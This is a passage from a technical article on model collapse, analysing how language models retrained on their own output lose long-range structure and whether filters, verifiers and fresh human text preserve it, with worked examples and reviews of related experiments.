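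½[(1+x) log₂(1+x) + (1−x) log₂(1−x)]

| Generation | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0007 | 0.079 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 10 | below 0.0001 | 0.0083 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 20 | below 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.095 | 1 |

Riis's simulation of a descriptive rule uses a copied share of λ = 0.8. At that value, the gap shrinks by almost half after one generation and by more than 99 percent after ten. It shrinks faster than the difference in frequencies because, close to the rollout, it is proportional to the square of that difference. Each later generation multiplies the gap by about λ², which is 0.64 here.

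The last column qualifies Riis's conclusion. Copying is descriptive by Riis's definition, since a copyist applies no standard, yet under pure copying every distribution reproduces itself, whatever its depth. The theorem therefore holds only if at least some text is regenerated. Models whose windows are too short for the corpus's depth destroy it when they regenerate text, and a descriptive rule does not stop them. The copies must also be long enough, because reposting three-word extracts preserves trigram frequencies but cuts every longer link. In a finite corpus, random copying still causes drift.

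The same table applies to a population of models with different windows. An order-3 model reproduces the trigrams of the 0011 text perfectly, so it has the same effect as a copyist on blocks of three tokens. If order-3 models rewrite 95 percent of the corpus in each generation and order-2 models rewrite 5 percent, the gap follows the column for λ = 0.95, halving in about five generations and eventually vanishing. A small minority of short-window writers is enough to make the whole corpus shallow unless something restores the lost structure.

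New human writing can restore some of the lost depth. Suppose a share δ of each generation is fresh text with the original structure, order-2 models regenerate a share g, and agents copy the rest. The difference from the rollout then settles at δ/(δ+g) of its original size. With equal amounts of fresh and regenerated text, half the difference remains, and the 0011 text keeps a gap of 0.19 bits. With twice as much regenerated text as fresh text, the gap settles at 0.08 bits. A steady supply of deep text therefore prevents complete loss even without a standard, but much of the gap still disappears.

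### Rewriting with very long contexts

The models that rewrite public text today have context windows far longer than two or three tokens. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), GPT-2 had a limit of 1,024 tokens, and current architectures handle more than a million. Scheibner and colleagues report four to five characters per token for English, so a million tokens is several novels' worth of text. If such a model were a perfectly fitted n-gram model, regeneration would erase only the links that reach further back than its window.

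How much structure lies beyond such a window depends on how the value of context declines with distance. Scheibner and colleagues gave four open language models excerpts of real text and measured their prediction loss on the next character, in bits. On web pages, the loss was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off. In poetry, it did seem to level off. A million-token window holds several hundred times more text than 10,000 characters.

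But the gains may not stop at any length. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, measured how much each doubling of the context helps in long documents. The gain shrank with length as a power law but was present at every length they measured. If this pattern continues indefinitely, natural language is not n-shallow for any n. Under their formula, this would mean that a window of length C loses K·C^(−η) bits per symbol, where K and η are positive constants, so a longer window reduces the loss but never removes it. They measured the gains with language models, so the results leave out any structure that the models cannot use.

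A long window also does not ensure that a model reproduces everything inside it. Riis's models have exact frequencies for every context, but a neural network with a long window has to generalise from similar contexts, and it can get links wrong at any distance. In Liu's chain of retrained GPT-2 models, question marks became 92 percent rarer in ten rounds. The length of the window cannot explain that fall, because the generated texts fitted easily into it, though the sampling settings may explain part of it.

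Evidence from a much stronger model is harder to interpret. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, compared 100 stories by GPT-5, averaging 600,000 characters, with books of similar length from Project Gutenberg, a free library. The test used repeated strings of characters to estimate how quickly the variety of strings grows with their length. This variety grew faster in GPT-5's stories, which Tanaka-Ishii interprets as weaker reuse of earlier material. The longest repeated passage, however, was on average about as long in GPT-5's stories as in the books. The books are also older than the stories, and GPT-5's developers trained it to do more than imitate text, so either factor could contribute to the differences. Still, the comparison suggests that a model with a long context window can write book-length text whose statistics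 differ from those of human books.

Operators may not use the whole context window. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that generating text from a long context can cost up to seven times as much, and that leading models lose little or no accuracy on long tasks if software frequently condenses the earlier context. Unlike a short n-gram window, a condensed context can carry a fact forward from far back. But the tests measured task success, and a model could complete a task while losing much of the detail that made the original text deep.

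For long-context models, then, Theorem 2(a) describes the best case for unlimited, perfectly fitted rewriting, which may be good enough for most documents. The larger risk, which the theorem does not cover, is that models lose structure within their context windows.

### Publishing only the likeliest token

All the results so far assume that models sample each token in proportion to its probability. In practice, many systems favour likely tokens even more, often through a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and below 1 the most likely tokens become more likely.

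This advantage compounds when models retrain on their own output. If an order-1 model has two words at 60 and 40 percent, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises the more common word to 69 percent after one generation, 84 after two and 96 after three, even with unlimited text. The loop no longer mirrors the corpus, although frequency is its only standard. In Liu's chain, which ran at a temperature of 0.9, GPT-2's perplexity on its own output fell from 41 to 13 over ten rounds, as one would expect if its text was becoming more predictable, though repeated fine-tuning on similar text could have the same effect.

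At T = 0, the model always publishes the likeliest token. Each context then has a single continuation, and every text eventually repeats itself. A corpus can still contain several repeating texts, because different documents start from different contexts. Riis proves that such a mixture reproduces itself only if no two of its texts share a context. If two texts continue the same context differently, the model publishes only the more common continuation.

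Suppose 70 percent of a corpus repeats 001 and 30 percent repeats 01. After 10, the first text continues with 0 and the second with 1. An order-3 model that samples keeps both continuations at their current frequencies. If it instead outputs only the most likely token, it always continues with 0. Every document from then on repeats 001, so the minority text disappears in one generation, even without sampling error.

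For order-3 models of two-symbol text, each of the six repeating texts, including 0011, still reproduces itself, but few of their mixtures do. Mixtures of the all-0s, all-1s and alternating texts reproduce themselves in any proportions. The only other mixtures that do are 011011… with all 0s and 001001… with all 1s. The 0011 text uses all four contexts, so no mixture of it with another text reproduces itself. The four-dimensional body shrinks to a triangle, two line segments and one isolated point.

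Something similar happens when language models repeatedly rephrase a sentence. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) took the first sentences of 450 books, film scripts and news articles and had four models rephrase each one over 50 successive rounds. When the models always chose the likeliest token, most chains soon settled on one sentence or a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Sampling produced many more distinct sentences. The models stayed fixed between rounds, so the experiment shows how a model's existing preferences lead to loops, not how those preferences change. Sentences still repeated when GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash took turns. When GPT-4o mini rephrased whole paragraphs with sampling, it rarely repeated one exactly within 50 rounds,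 but individual sentences kept recurring.

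## When does a standard keep depth, and what does it cost?

Under a descriptive rule, whatever the models' windows miss eventually disappears from the corpus. A normative rule can prevent this because it tests text against something other than the corpus's current statistics. Riis defines a normative rule as one under which agents score, filter or verify their drafts against some criterion before publishing them. The criterion can be external, such as an experiment or a unit test (an automated check on a piece of code), or internal, such as the validity of a deduction.

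Riis uses proofs as an example of how a standard could protect depth. A model's window may cover only a few lines, but the last line of a proof has to follow from assumptions that may lie far outside it. If a journal publishes only valid proofs, its texts contain links between distant lines that a short-window model could produce only by luck.

### What Theorem 2(b) assumes

Theorem 2(b) is about soft rules, which make weaker texts less likely to appear without excluding them. It applies to standards that demand "structure that no order-n continuation law can produce", where a continuation law is a model's table of next-token probabilities. Under such a rule, any corpus that reproduces itself has a positive depth gap. The gap is at most

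L × log₂ s

bits per block, where s is the number of different tokens and L = r − n is the number of tokens in the block after the first n.

The proof of this limit uses the token-by-token split of the depth gap. Each of the L later tokens contributes the amount by which more distant context improves its prediction. That amount cannot exceed the uncertainty left after the model has used its window, which is at most log₂ s bits for a token with s possible values. Adding the contributions of the L tokens gives the limit.

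Some texts reach the limit exactly. They look random within the model's window but are fully predictable with more context. The repeating text 0011 does this for order-2 models because each of the four pairs occurs once per cycle. The repeating text 00010111 does it for order-3 models because each of the eight trigrams occurs once per cycle. Such texts are called de Bruijn sequences, and they exist for every vocabulary and every order n.

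Ordinary prose stays well below the limit. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, log₂ s is about 15 bits. But in Jurafsky and Martin's test on the *Wall Street Journal*, two words of context left about 6.8 bits of uncertainty per word, so the words before those two could reduce it by at most that much. The limit also applies to every corpus, however it was produced, so we can't use it to learn anything specific about standards.

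The other half of the theorem, that the gap stays positive, is mostly contained in its premise. If no order-n model can produce what the standard requires, a corpus that meets the standard cannot be n-shallow. The theorem does not identify which real standards satisfy this condition, and it gives no minimum for the gap, which could be tiny.

Many standards do not meet the condition. Suppose an editor rejects every block of digits that contains the pair 11. This rule is normative, but an order-2 model can learn it completely. After one round of filtering, the corpus contains no 11, so the next model gives that pair a probability of zero. Every later draft passes, and the corpus becomes 2-shallow. A spelling check on a letter-by-letter model would have a similar weakness, because it mostly enforces patterns among nearby letters.

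The theorem also does not cover hard rules, which reject everything below a threshold. Suppose a site publishes only the higher-scoring of two continuations, and the scores depend partly on the corpus, as they would if the site rewarded novelty. If the scores are 0.51 and 0.49, the site publishes only the first continuation. A slight change in the corpus could reverse the scores, and the site would then publish only the second.

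Riis's soft rule instead gives each continuation a weight of e^(βU), where U is its score and β sets how strict the rule is. At β = 10, the same two scores split the space about 55 to 45, and reversing them only changes this to 45 to 55. Because small changes in the corpus now have small effects, it is easier to prove that the process converges. Riis expects a unique end point in favourable cases, where each round brings any two corpora closer together. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) proved convergence for some related loops where the argument from shrinking distances fails. Their models retrain on real data mixed with their own output, after people with differing preferences have filtered that output.

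### A filter for coin flips

A hard rule can also be well behaved, as long as its criterion does not depend on the corpus. Suppose an order-2 model starts as a fair coin and writes separate blocks of three digits. An editor accepts a block only if its third digit differs from its first. The model writes all eight possible blocks equally often, and the editor accepts 001, 011, 100 and 110. Each makes up a quarter of the new corpus, which therefore has the same trigram frequencies as the 0011 text and a depth gap of 1 bit.

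The next model cannot learn the rule, because an order-2 model fitted to these frequencies is again a fair coin. Half of its blocks fail, and the other half again form a corpus with a gap of 1 bit. The same happens in every later generation. A fair coin's unfiltered output has no depth, so the editor has to create the depth in every round, including the first.

The coin can start out biased. If it lands on 0 in 70 percent of flips, 70 percent of the accepted blocks contain 00 and the rest contain 11. If each new model learns from both pairs in every block, the share with 00 falls to 61 percent in the next generation, then to 56 and 53 percent in the two after that. The share approaches one half, where the corpus matches the 0011 text.

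But the editor can only choose from what the model writes. If the pair 11 has disappeared from the corpus, the model never writes 011 or 110, so the editor cannot accept them, and all later corpora consist of 001 and 100. If even one block in a thousand still contains 11, and the corpus is large enough that the pair isn't lost by chance, the filter brings it back to its full share. A standard can therefore restore a pattern only while some examples of it remain, so it does not replace the protection against drift that old or new human text provides.

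### The price of a bit

The cost of this filter is the half of the drafts that the editor throws away. The same calculation works for any yes/no rule. Suppose a model writes blocks with distribution Q, and a share a of them passes. The filter removes the failures and leaves the proportions among the rest unchanged, so each passing block becomes 1/a times as frequent. If P is the distribution of accepted blocks, then

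D(P‖Q) = log₂(1/a)

because P(x)/Q(x) is 1/a for every block that passes. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a paper on simulating rare events, uses the same constant ratio. When the corpus reproduces itself, Q is the corpus's own rollout, so this divergence is the depth gap. With half the blocks passing, it is 1 bit.

This assumes that each n-gram is as frequent at the start of a block as later in it, which is true in the coin example. Otherwise, the difference in frequency accounts for part of the divergence, and the depth gap is smaller than log₂(1/a).

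The relation also explains why the ban on 11 leaves no depth: once the model has learned the ban, every draft passes, so a = 1 and log₂(1/a) = 0. A yes/no rule that every published block must pass keeps a gap only while the models that write the text keep failing it.

Each additional bit of gap doubles the average number of drafts needed. Suppose every digit after the second in a ten-digit binary block must differ from the digit two places before it. Only 4 of the 1,024 possible blocks pass, so the gap is 8 bits and it takes the coin 256 drafts on average to produce one. A gap of 20 bits would take about a million drafts.

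A softer rule must also reject some blocks to keep a gap. Suppose the editor of the three-digit blocks accepts a quarter of those that break the rule and all those that follow it. The overall acceptance rate rises to 62.5 percent, which allows a gap of up to 0.68 bits. The actual gap is 0.28 bits, because a fifth of the accepted blocks now break the rule. In general, if a rule accepts each block with some probability between 0 and 1, and its overall acceptance rate is a, it keeps a gap of at most log₂(1/a). It reaches that maximum only if every block it can accept has the same chance of being accepted.

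Another common way to apply a standard is to rank drafts. A writer produces a fixed number of drafts and publishes the best one, instead of waiting for one that passes. Many papers had used the formula log n − (n−1)/n for how far this shifts the distribution of the output, where n is the number of drafts and the logarithm is natural. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula gives only an upper limit. The paper illustrates this with two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. The coin example has the same form, since a block either passes or fails. The table converts the paper's results to bits.

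| Drafts per published block | Published blocks that follow the rule | Depth gap | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.96 | 1.74 |

With two drafts per block, ranking yields a gap of only 0.19 bits. If the writer instead keeps drafting until one passes, the gap is the full 1 bit, and this also takes two drafts on average. Ranking wastes the second draft when the first is already good, and it results in a bad one being published when both fail.

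The same exponential growth appears in importance sampling, where a statistician estimates an average under one distribution by reweighting samples from another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that under fairly general conditions this takes about e^D samples, where D is the divergence between the two distributions in natural units, or equivalently 2 to the power of the divergence in bits. Far fewer samples give poor estimates because the few that would matter most are usually missing.

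### Cheaper ways to meet a standard

The writer's work grows exponentially when they have to finish each block before learning whether it is acceptable. If the editor can check after every digit, the writer only has to redraw the digit that failed. In the ten-digit example, each of the last eight digits takes two tries on average, so an acceptable block takes an average of 18 digits. Waiting for a complete block to pass requires drawing an average of 2,560. The corpus is the same in both cases, with a gap of 8 bits, but checking each digit means the expected tries for the last eight digits are added rather than multiplied.

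Some standards don't allow such early checks. A test of a complete program can't run on its first ten lines. A proof checker can reject an invalid step as soon as it appears, but a valid step may still not help complete the proof.

Early checks can also distort the result. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes five digits at random and only 17 strings are valid. Of these, only 00000 starts with a 0. If the software blocks any digit that would make a valid string impossible, the model starts with 0 half the time and must then write 00000. That string therefore appears with probability 1/2, compared with 1/17 if the software discards invalid strings after they are complete. Both methods publish only valid strings, but in very different proportions.

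A writer with a longer window can also avoid rejections by learning to meet the standard. Trained on the accepted three-digit blocks, an order-3 model learns that the third digit always differs from the first, and from then on all its drafts pass. The corpus still has a gap of 1 bit for an order-2 model, but keeping that gap no longer requires rejecting drafts. Rejections therefore persist only when the standard requires structure that the writing models cannot learn, whether because of their windows or their training. For the long-context models that now write public text, a strict standard may lead to many rejections at first and fewer as the models learn to meet it.

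### When only some text passes through the filter

No editor checks the whole web, so suppose that only a share γ of each new corpus consists of blocks that passed the three-digit rule, and the order-2 model writes the rest unchecked. Half of the unchecked blocks follow the rule by chance. Each of the four acceptable trigrams then has frequency (1+γ)/8, and each of the other four has (1−γ)/8. These are the frequencies from the copying example with γ in place of x, so the same formula gives the depth gap.

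| Share filtered | Rejected drafts per published block | Depth gap in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.03 |

Filtering less of the text reduces the benefit much faster than it reduces the number of rejections. Filtering half the text takes half as many rejections as filtering all of it but keeps less than a fifth of the gap. When the filtered share γ is small, the gap is roughly proportional to γ², so halving γ cuts the gap to about a quarter.

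Copying makes partial filtering more effective. Suppose that in each generation, 20 percent of the corpus is new text that passed the filter, 5 percent is new unfiltered text, and agents copy the other 75 percent from the existing corpus. The gap settles at 0.53 bits, the same as when the filter covers 80 percent of a fully rewritten corpus. The long-run gap depends on the filtered share of the new text, which is also 80 percent here (20 out of 25). A platform that filters only a small part of its archive each year could therefore keep much of the archive's depth, if little unfiltered text enters at the same time.

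A filter on every block can still miss links between blocks. Suppose someone joins the accepted three-digit blocks in random order into one long text. Only a third of its trigrams lie within a single block. The others cross a boundary, where the editor never compared the digits. The gap drops from 1 bit to 0.08. A check on individual paragraphs likewise cannot protect a link between chapters.

### Judging one token at a time

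Riis also gives a formula for agents who apply a standard while they write. Such an agent looks at each possible next token and estimates how likely the text is to meet the criterion if it continues with that token. Tokens with better prospects get more weight:

q(a | c) = p(a | c) × w(a | c) / V(c)

Here c is the context of the last n−1 tokens, and p(a | c) is the fitted model's probability for token a. The factor w(a | c) is the chance that a continuation starting with a will pass, and V(c) is the chance of passing averaged over all possible next tokens. By Bayes' rule, q is the distribution of the next token among continuations that pass.

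If an agent applies this formula separately at each token, its text is shallow under any standard. The factor w depends on the same n−1 tokens as p, so q is also an order-n model. Its probabilities may differ from the original model's, but its text contains no links beyond the window.

In the coin example, the formula has no effect, and the agent publishes coin flips even though it looks ahead at every step. Suppose the last digit was 0, and the rule requires the digit after next to be 1. Whichever digit comes next, the one after it has a 50 percent chance of being 1, so the agent flips a coin to choose. One step later, when the choice would matter, the 0 has left the agent's window, and the agent applies the formula to the newer digit instead.

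To enforce the rule, the agent would have to remember the whole block so far. After 01, it would know that a 0 is certain to fail and a 1 certain to pass. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the exact version of this procedure for software that forces a model's output to fit a formal grammar, such as a programming language's. The correct weight for each candidate token is its chance of leading to a valid text, given everything written so far. Blocking only the tokens that make a valid text impossible introduces an error at each step, with an upper limit that depends on how much those chances differ among the remaining tokens.

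Riis's theorem avoids the problem by treating look-ahead agents as publishers of complete blocks of r tokens. Sampling several drafts and discarding those that fail fits this description if the check covers the whole draft. Riis also observes that look-ahead may barely change next-token probabilities while the corpus keeps a positive gap. The coin example is an extreme case, because the first digits of accepted blocks are as random as those of rejected ones. Accepted and rejected blocks differ only in how their digits combine, so comparing next-token probabilities within the model's window would not show whether a standard is working.

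### Riis's simulation

Riis tested Theorem 2 by running two versions of the loop for 40 generations with the same starting corpus. The texts used five different tokens. In each generation, order-3 models wrote 20 percent of the new corpus, and look-ahead agents supplied the other 80 percent. In the descriptive version, these agents reused five-token blocks from the current corpus. In the normative version, they published blocks from a fixed target, a random distribution over 30 five-token blocks.

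After 40 generations, the gap was below 0.00001 bits in the descriptive version and 2.57 bits in the normative one. The theoretical limit for these settings is 2 × log₂ 5, or about 4.64 bits. Both versions had stabilized by then, so a stable corpus is not necessarily shallow.

The simulation is weaker evidence for standards than it appears from these numbers, because the normative agents don't filter anything, and nothing the models write affects what the agents publish. Four fifths of every corpus comes from a source that is deep by construction. This is closer to adding fresh human text in each generation than to having an editor accept and reject drafts. The simulation therefore doesn't show whether a filter could have extracted such a corpus from the models' own output.

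The descriptive version is also an easy case, because its starting corpus was the output of an order-3 model and had little depth to lose. A stronger test would start both versions from the same deep corpus and give the normative agents only the models' drafts to choose from.

The figure of 2.57 bits also measures more than depth. Riis's proof of the upper limit assumes that the corpus and its rollout have the same trigram frequencies, but in the simulation they did not. The absolute differences between the frequencies of the opening trigrams add up to 1.06, where 2 would mean no overlap. By Pinsker's inequality, which converts such a difference into a minimum divergence, this mismatch accounts for at least 0.8 of the 2.57 bits. That leaves at most about 1.8 bits for structure beyond the models' window, still far more than in the descriptive version. The mismatch probably arises because the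 target is a random list of blocks, whose opening trigrams need not be as frequent as those in the middle or at the end.

The paper also reports the normative result inconsistently. Riis gives it as 2.57 bits in the text and captions, and the title of the appendix chart gives 2.571. The title of the corresponding chart in the main article gives 0.109 for the same settings. Both values are positive, as the theorem requires, but the larger is more than twenty times the smaller. The curves in the main article's chart also cover a much narrower range, so that chart may come from an earlier run with a different target.

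### What a standard removes

Riis also tested an acceptance rule on real prose, the Conan Doyle corpus. Trigram models generated 120,000 tokens in each of ten generations, with and without a look-ahead filter, and Riis repeated the experiment five times. The filter favoured words after which the model could continue for at least five more steps without backing off to a shorter context. As rare contexts disappeared, the unfiltered models backed off more often. The filter let models use their full two-word context for longer, but their text became more repetitive. Riis describes the experiment as illustrative, not confirmatory.

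Riis's run shows that an acceptance rule can keep models fluent within their windows and still reduce the variety of what they write. It does not test whether a standard keeps depth. The agents applied the formula token by token, so each generation's text came from an order-3 model with altered probabilities. The criterion also came from the corpus, since it accepted a continuation if its trigrams already occurred there. Under Riis's distinction, that criterion is closer to a descriptive rule than to a check for quality or correctness.

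A filter that keeps depth must reduce variety somewhat, because regeneration adds combinations that were not in the corpus and the filter has to remove them. In the coin example, entropy falls from 3 bits per block in the drafts to 2 in the accepted blocks. This loss is harmless if the rejected blocks are really worse. The more serious danger is that the filter also reduces variety among the good blocks.

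A strict yes/no rule does not do this by itself. The editor of the three-digit blocks treats all four acceptable blocks alike, so none becomes more common than the others except through drift. The effect of a preference, however, can build up over generations. Suppose two equally good stories start out equally common, readers are 10 percent more likely to accept one of them, and each new model exactly reproduces the proportions in its training text. After 50 generations, the favoured story is 117 times as common as the other, even with unlimited text.

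A preference builds up only if the model can learn it. When the editor of the three-digit blocks accepts a quarter of the blocks that break the rule, the share of accepted blocks that follow it stays at 80 percent for order-2 models, which can't learn the preference. Order-3 models can, so the share rises from 80 to 94 and then to 98 percent. This ability to learn makes a standard easier to meet, but it also lets an arbitrary preference take over.

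Other theoretical work has found the same tendency. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies models retrained on outputs that people select, while those people's tastes shift towards what the models produce. If the training data include no outside text or images, an item with even a slight advantage eventually replaces all the others, and which item this is can depend on the starting point. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) reports that selecting for a single objective can make even a model with very varied output collapse. Mixing in real data helps but does not fully restore the variety, so the paper studies selection that serves several preferences at once.

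Rejected drafts can also be useful. Riis points out that a filter may help people and models imitate finished work, such as a correct proof or a program that passes its tests. But someone learning to find proofs or repair programs may also need the failed attempts, which a corpus of accepted work leaves out.

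## Has filtering preserved structure in real chains of learners?

The models in the calculations so far learn only by counting. People and neural networks also generalise, which means they guess at a pattern behind their examples and apply it to cases they have not seen. In chains of such learners, a filter could therefore influence how each learner writes, as well as which texts survive.

### Chains of people

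The clearest demonstration comes from *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Kirby, Cornish and Smith, 2008), in which 80 students were asked to learn an "alien" language of written labels for 27 pictures. The pictures showed every combination of three shapes, three colours and three kinds of movement. The first labels were random strings of two to four syllables. Each student studied about half of the labels and then typed a label for all 27 pictures, and the next student learned from those answers. The students did not know that their material came from another person, and they were trying to copy the language rather than improve it.

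Four chains of ten people ran without a filter. In four more chains, the experimenters removed ambiguous labels before each participant began. If a label in the study set was paired with several pictures, they kept one of those pairings at random and dropped the others. This rule is normative in Riis's sense because it requires one meaning per label, however common the label is. The table shows how many different labels each chain still had.

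| Chain | After 1 person | After 5 people | After 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered 1 | 17 | 4 | 2 |
| Unfiltered 2 | 17 | 6 | 4 |
| Unfiltered 3 | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Unfiltered 4 | 23 | 11 | 4 |
| Filtered 1 | 23 | 21 | 16 |
| Filtered 2 | 26 | 16 | 12 |
| Filtered 3 | 11 | 17 | 12 |
| Filtered 4 | 19 | 17 | 23 |

The unfiltered languages became easy to learn because they lost distinctions, and one participant concluded that "color is not important to these aliens". By the eighth participant in one chain, everything that moved horizontally was "tuge", everything that spiralled was "poi", and only bouncing objects had separate names for their shapes. Anyone who learned this pattern could label pictures they had never studied, and towards the end of some chains participants passed the language on without error.

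The filter blocked that solution, because an ambiguous label could reach the next person with only one of its meanings. The languages still became easier to learn, but in a different way. In one filtered chain, all but one of the labels came to have separate parts for colour, shape and movement. This pattern appeared by the sixth participant and lasted until the end, although some of the parts changed. The filter only removed duplicates. The participants, who didn't know about it, introduced the parts themselves because they had to name pictures they had not studied.

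Lost distinctions could also return. The third filtered chain fell to 11 labels after one person but was back at 20 after eight, and the fourth had all 27 again after nine. A person who knows the parts can assemble a missing label, whereas an n-gram model cannot produce a word missing from its corpus.

The filter does not seem to have increased structure. Kirby and colleagues scored structure by how consistently similar pictures had similar labels, in standard deviations above a random assignment of labels. The score rose by 5.6 on average without the filter and by 6.8 with it. Each group had four chains, which varied widely, so that difference is too small to mean much.

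This structure is also not depth as Riis defines it. Suppose each label in a regular language combines one of three colour parts, one of three shape parts and one of three movement parts. All 27 combinations occur equally often, so an order-2 model that treats each part as a token regenerates the list exactly, and the depth gap is zero. For the random labels at the start, the depth gap would almost certainly be above zero, because an order-2 model of their syllables would produce labels that were not on the list. The filtered chains preserved a link between labels and pictures while the labels became shallower. That link would count towards depth only if the corpus also described each picture, far enough away from its label.

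### Convergence to the verifier's beliefs

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a similar loop in which a model generates examples, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the next model trains on the accepted examples. The verifier can be a person, a program or another model, and it may be wrong. The theory covers linear regression, but the simpler case of estimating a single average shows how the loop works.

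Suppose a quantity has a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model trained on too little data estimates the average as 1. It generates values around 1, the verifier accepts those between −2.5 and 1.5, and the next model takes the average of the accepted values. The verifier's range is centered on −0.5, so it is also off, but by less than the first model's estimate. With unlimited draws in each round, the estimates are as follows.

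| Round | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.03 |
| 4 | −0.10 |
| 5 | −0.19 |
| 10 | −0.42 |
| Limit | −0.50 |

The model improves for three rounds, nearly reaching the true average, and then moves away from it. At first the filter cuts off far more high values than low ones, which pulls the average down. The pull stops only when the filter cuts equally on both sides, at the middle of the verifier's range. Stopping after the third round would give the best model, but nobody could identify that round without knowing the true average.

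A stricter verifier with the same centre changes the speed but not the destination. If it accepts only values between −1.5 and 0.5, the estimate drops to −0.11 after one round and −0.39 after two. For regression with many coefficients, Yi and colleagues prove that

E‖θₖ − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E‖θ₀ − θ_c‖² + noise

where θₖ stands for the model's coefficients after k rounds, θ_c for the centre of the verifier's beliefs, and ρ for a constant between 0 and 1. The noise comes from finite samples and vanishes if the number of accepted examples per round grows without limit. Without a verifier there is no pull in any direction, so larger samples can limit the accumulation of errors but cannot correct the errors already there.

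With a finite sample, filtering reduces variance but adds bias. The accepted values lie closer together than the generated ones, so the next estimate depends less on chance, but it also shifts towards the verifier's beliefs. A round of filtering helps if the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias. Even with a perfect verifier, filtering takes several rounds, because each round removes only part of the model's error.

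A verifier with a limit on only one side has no centre. In the same one-number setting, if it accepts everything below some value and rejects everything above it, the estimate eventually falls below any given number. An editor who cut every sentence over thirty words but never objected to a short one might have a similar effect on prose.

The convergence result assumes that the model can represent the verifier's criteria. The order-2 model in the earlier coin example cannot, but a neural network with a long window can probably learn much of the verifier's criteria, including its mistakes.

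### Handwritten digits and news summaries

Yi and colleagues then ran the loop on images of handwritten digits. They trained a small image generator on only 500 real images. They also trained a second network, the verifier, to tell real digits from generated ones. The strongest verifier was trained with all 60,000 real training images. In each of 40 rounds, they kept the 10 percent of generated images for each digit that the verifier scored as most real and retrained the generator on them.

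They measured quality mainly by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of an image-recognition network's responses to real and generated images; lower is better. With the strongest verifier, the best FID was 21.17 after 40 rounds, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000 images. Without filtering, the images degraded severely. Weaker verifiers, trained on fewer real images, led to smaller gains or deterioration.

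But the verifier was trained on 120 times as many real images as the generator, and filtering passed some of that extra information to the generator. When the generator itself started with all 60,000 images, filtering still prevented collapse but no longer improved the FID. The strongest gains therefore show that a verifier can improve a model when it is trained on much more real data than the model it filters for, but not that a loop can improve by selecting from its own output without outside information.

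This verifier compares images with the statistics of real digits, which stay outside the loop and do not change. The real digits therefore act as a fixed standard, although the comparison may sound like a descriptive rule.

In runs of 50 rounds, Yi and colleagues also measured the generator's loss on real digits it had not seen, to test how well it accounted for them. This loss improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened, ending at about 111, compared with 92.12 for a generator trained on all the real images. Meanwhile, the FID kept improving. Adding more generated images per round sped up the early gains but led to about the same end point, as the theory predicts. The digits became sharper, but the generator's coverage of the ways people write them did not improve as much. Yi and colleagues note that their verifier had no way to protect variety and tended to reject kinds of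 digit that were harder to generate.

In their language experiment, Yi and colleagues first trained SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter model, on an eighth of a set of news articles with human-written summaries. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles, and the researchers scored its summaries against the human ones, kept the top 12.5 percent and retrained the model on those. Scores on test articles rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. In the unfiltered chain, they fluctuated around their starting value.

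The human summaries again supplied information from outside the loop, since the model had initially trained on only an eighth of them. ROUGE-1, which Yi and colleagues used both to select summaries and to evaluate the model, is also a poor guide to structure. It counts the words that two texts share and ignores their order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" score the same. A model needs the article to choose the right words, so the score reflects some use of context, but it does not measure whether the sentences of a summary still fit together. The unfiltered chain's steady score therefore does not show whether its summaries stayed coherent either.

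### How good a verifier has to be

Human reference summaries and huge sets of real images are expensive, so it matters how much error a verifier can have. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, answered this for a task with two possible labels. Suppose a share p of the generated labels is wrong, and the verifier keeps a share φ of the correct labels and ψ of the wrong ones. With unlimited data, training on the accepted labels gives a perfect classifier if p is below

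p* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and one that is always wrong if p is above it. The threshold is the point at which correct and wrong labels are equally common among those accepted, because (1−p)φ then equals pψ. A verifier that keeps 90 percent of correct labels and 30 percent of wrong ones has a threshold of 75 percent. Even if 70 percent of the labels are wrong, the accepted ones are mostly right.

The sudden switch from perfect to useless happens because the classifier in the idealised setting follows the majority. If a model instead samples and can learn the difference between right and wrong answers, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by φ/ψ, which is three here.

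Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a neural network that predicts the eigenvalues of small matrices, a standard calculation in linear algebra. The network could often produce a good answer but not identify it. Its first choice was within 1 percent of the correct solution for 20.2 percent of matrices. At least one of its 50 leading candidates was that close for 60.4 percent, but choosing the candidate the network rated most probable lowered the figure to 19.2 percent.

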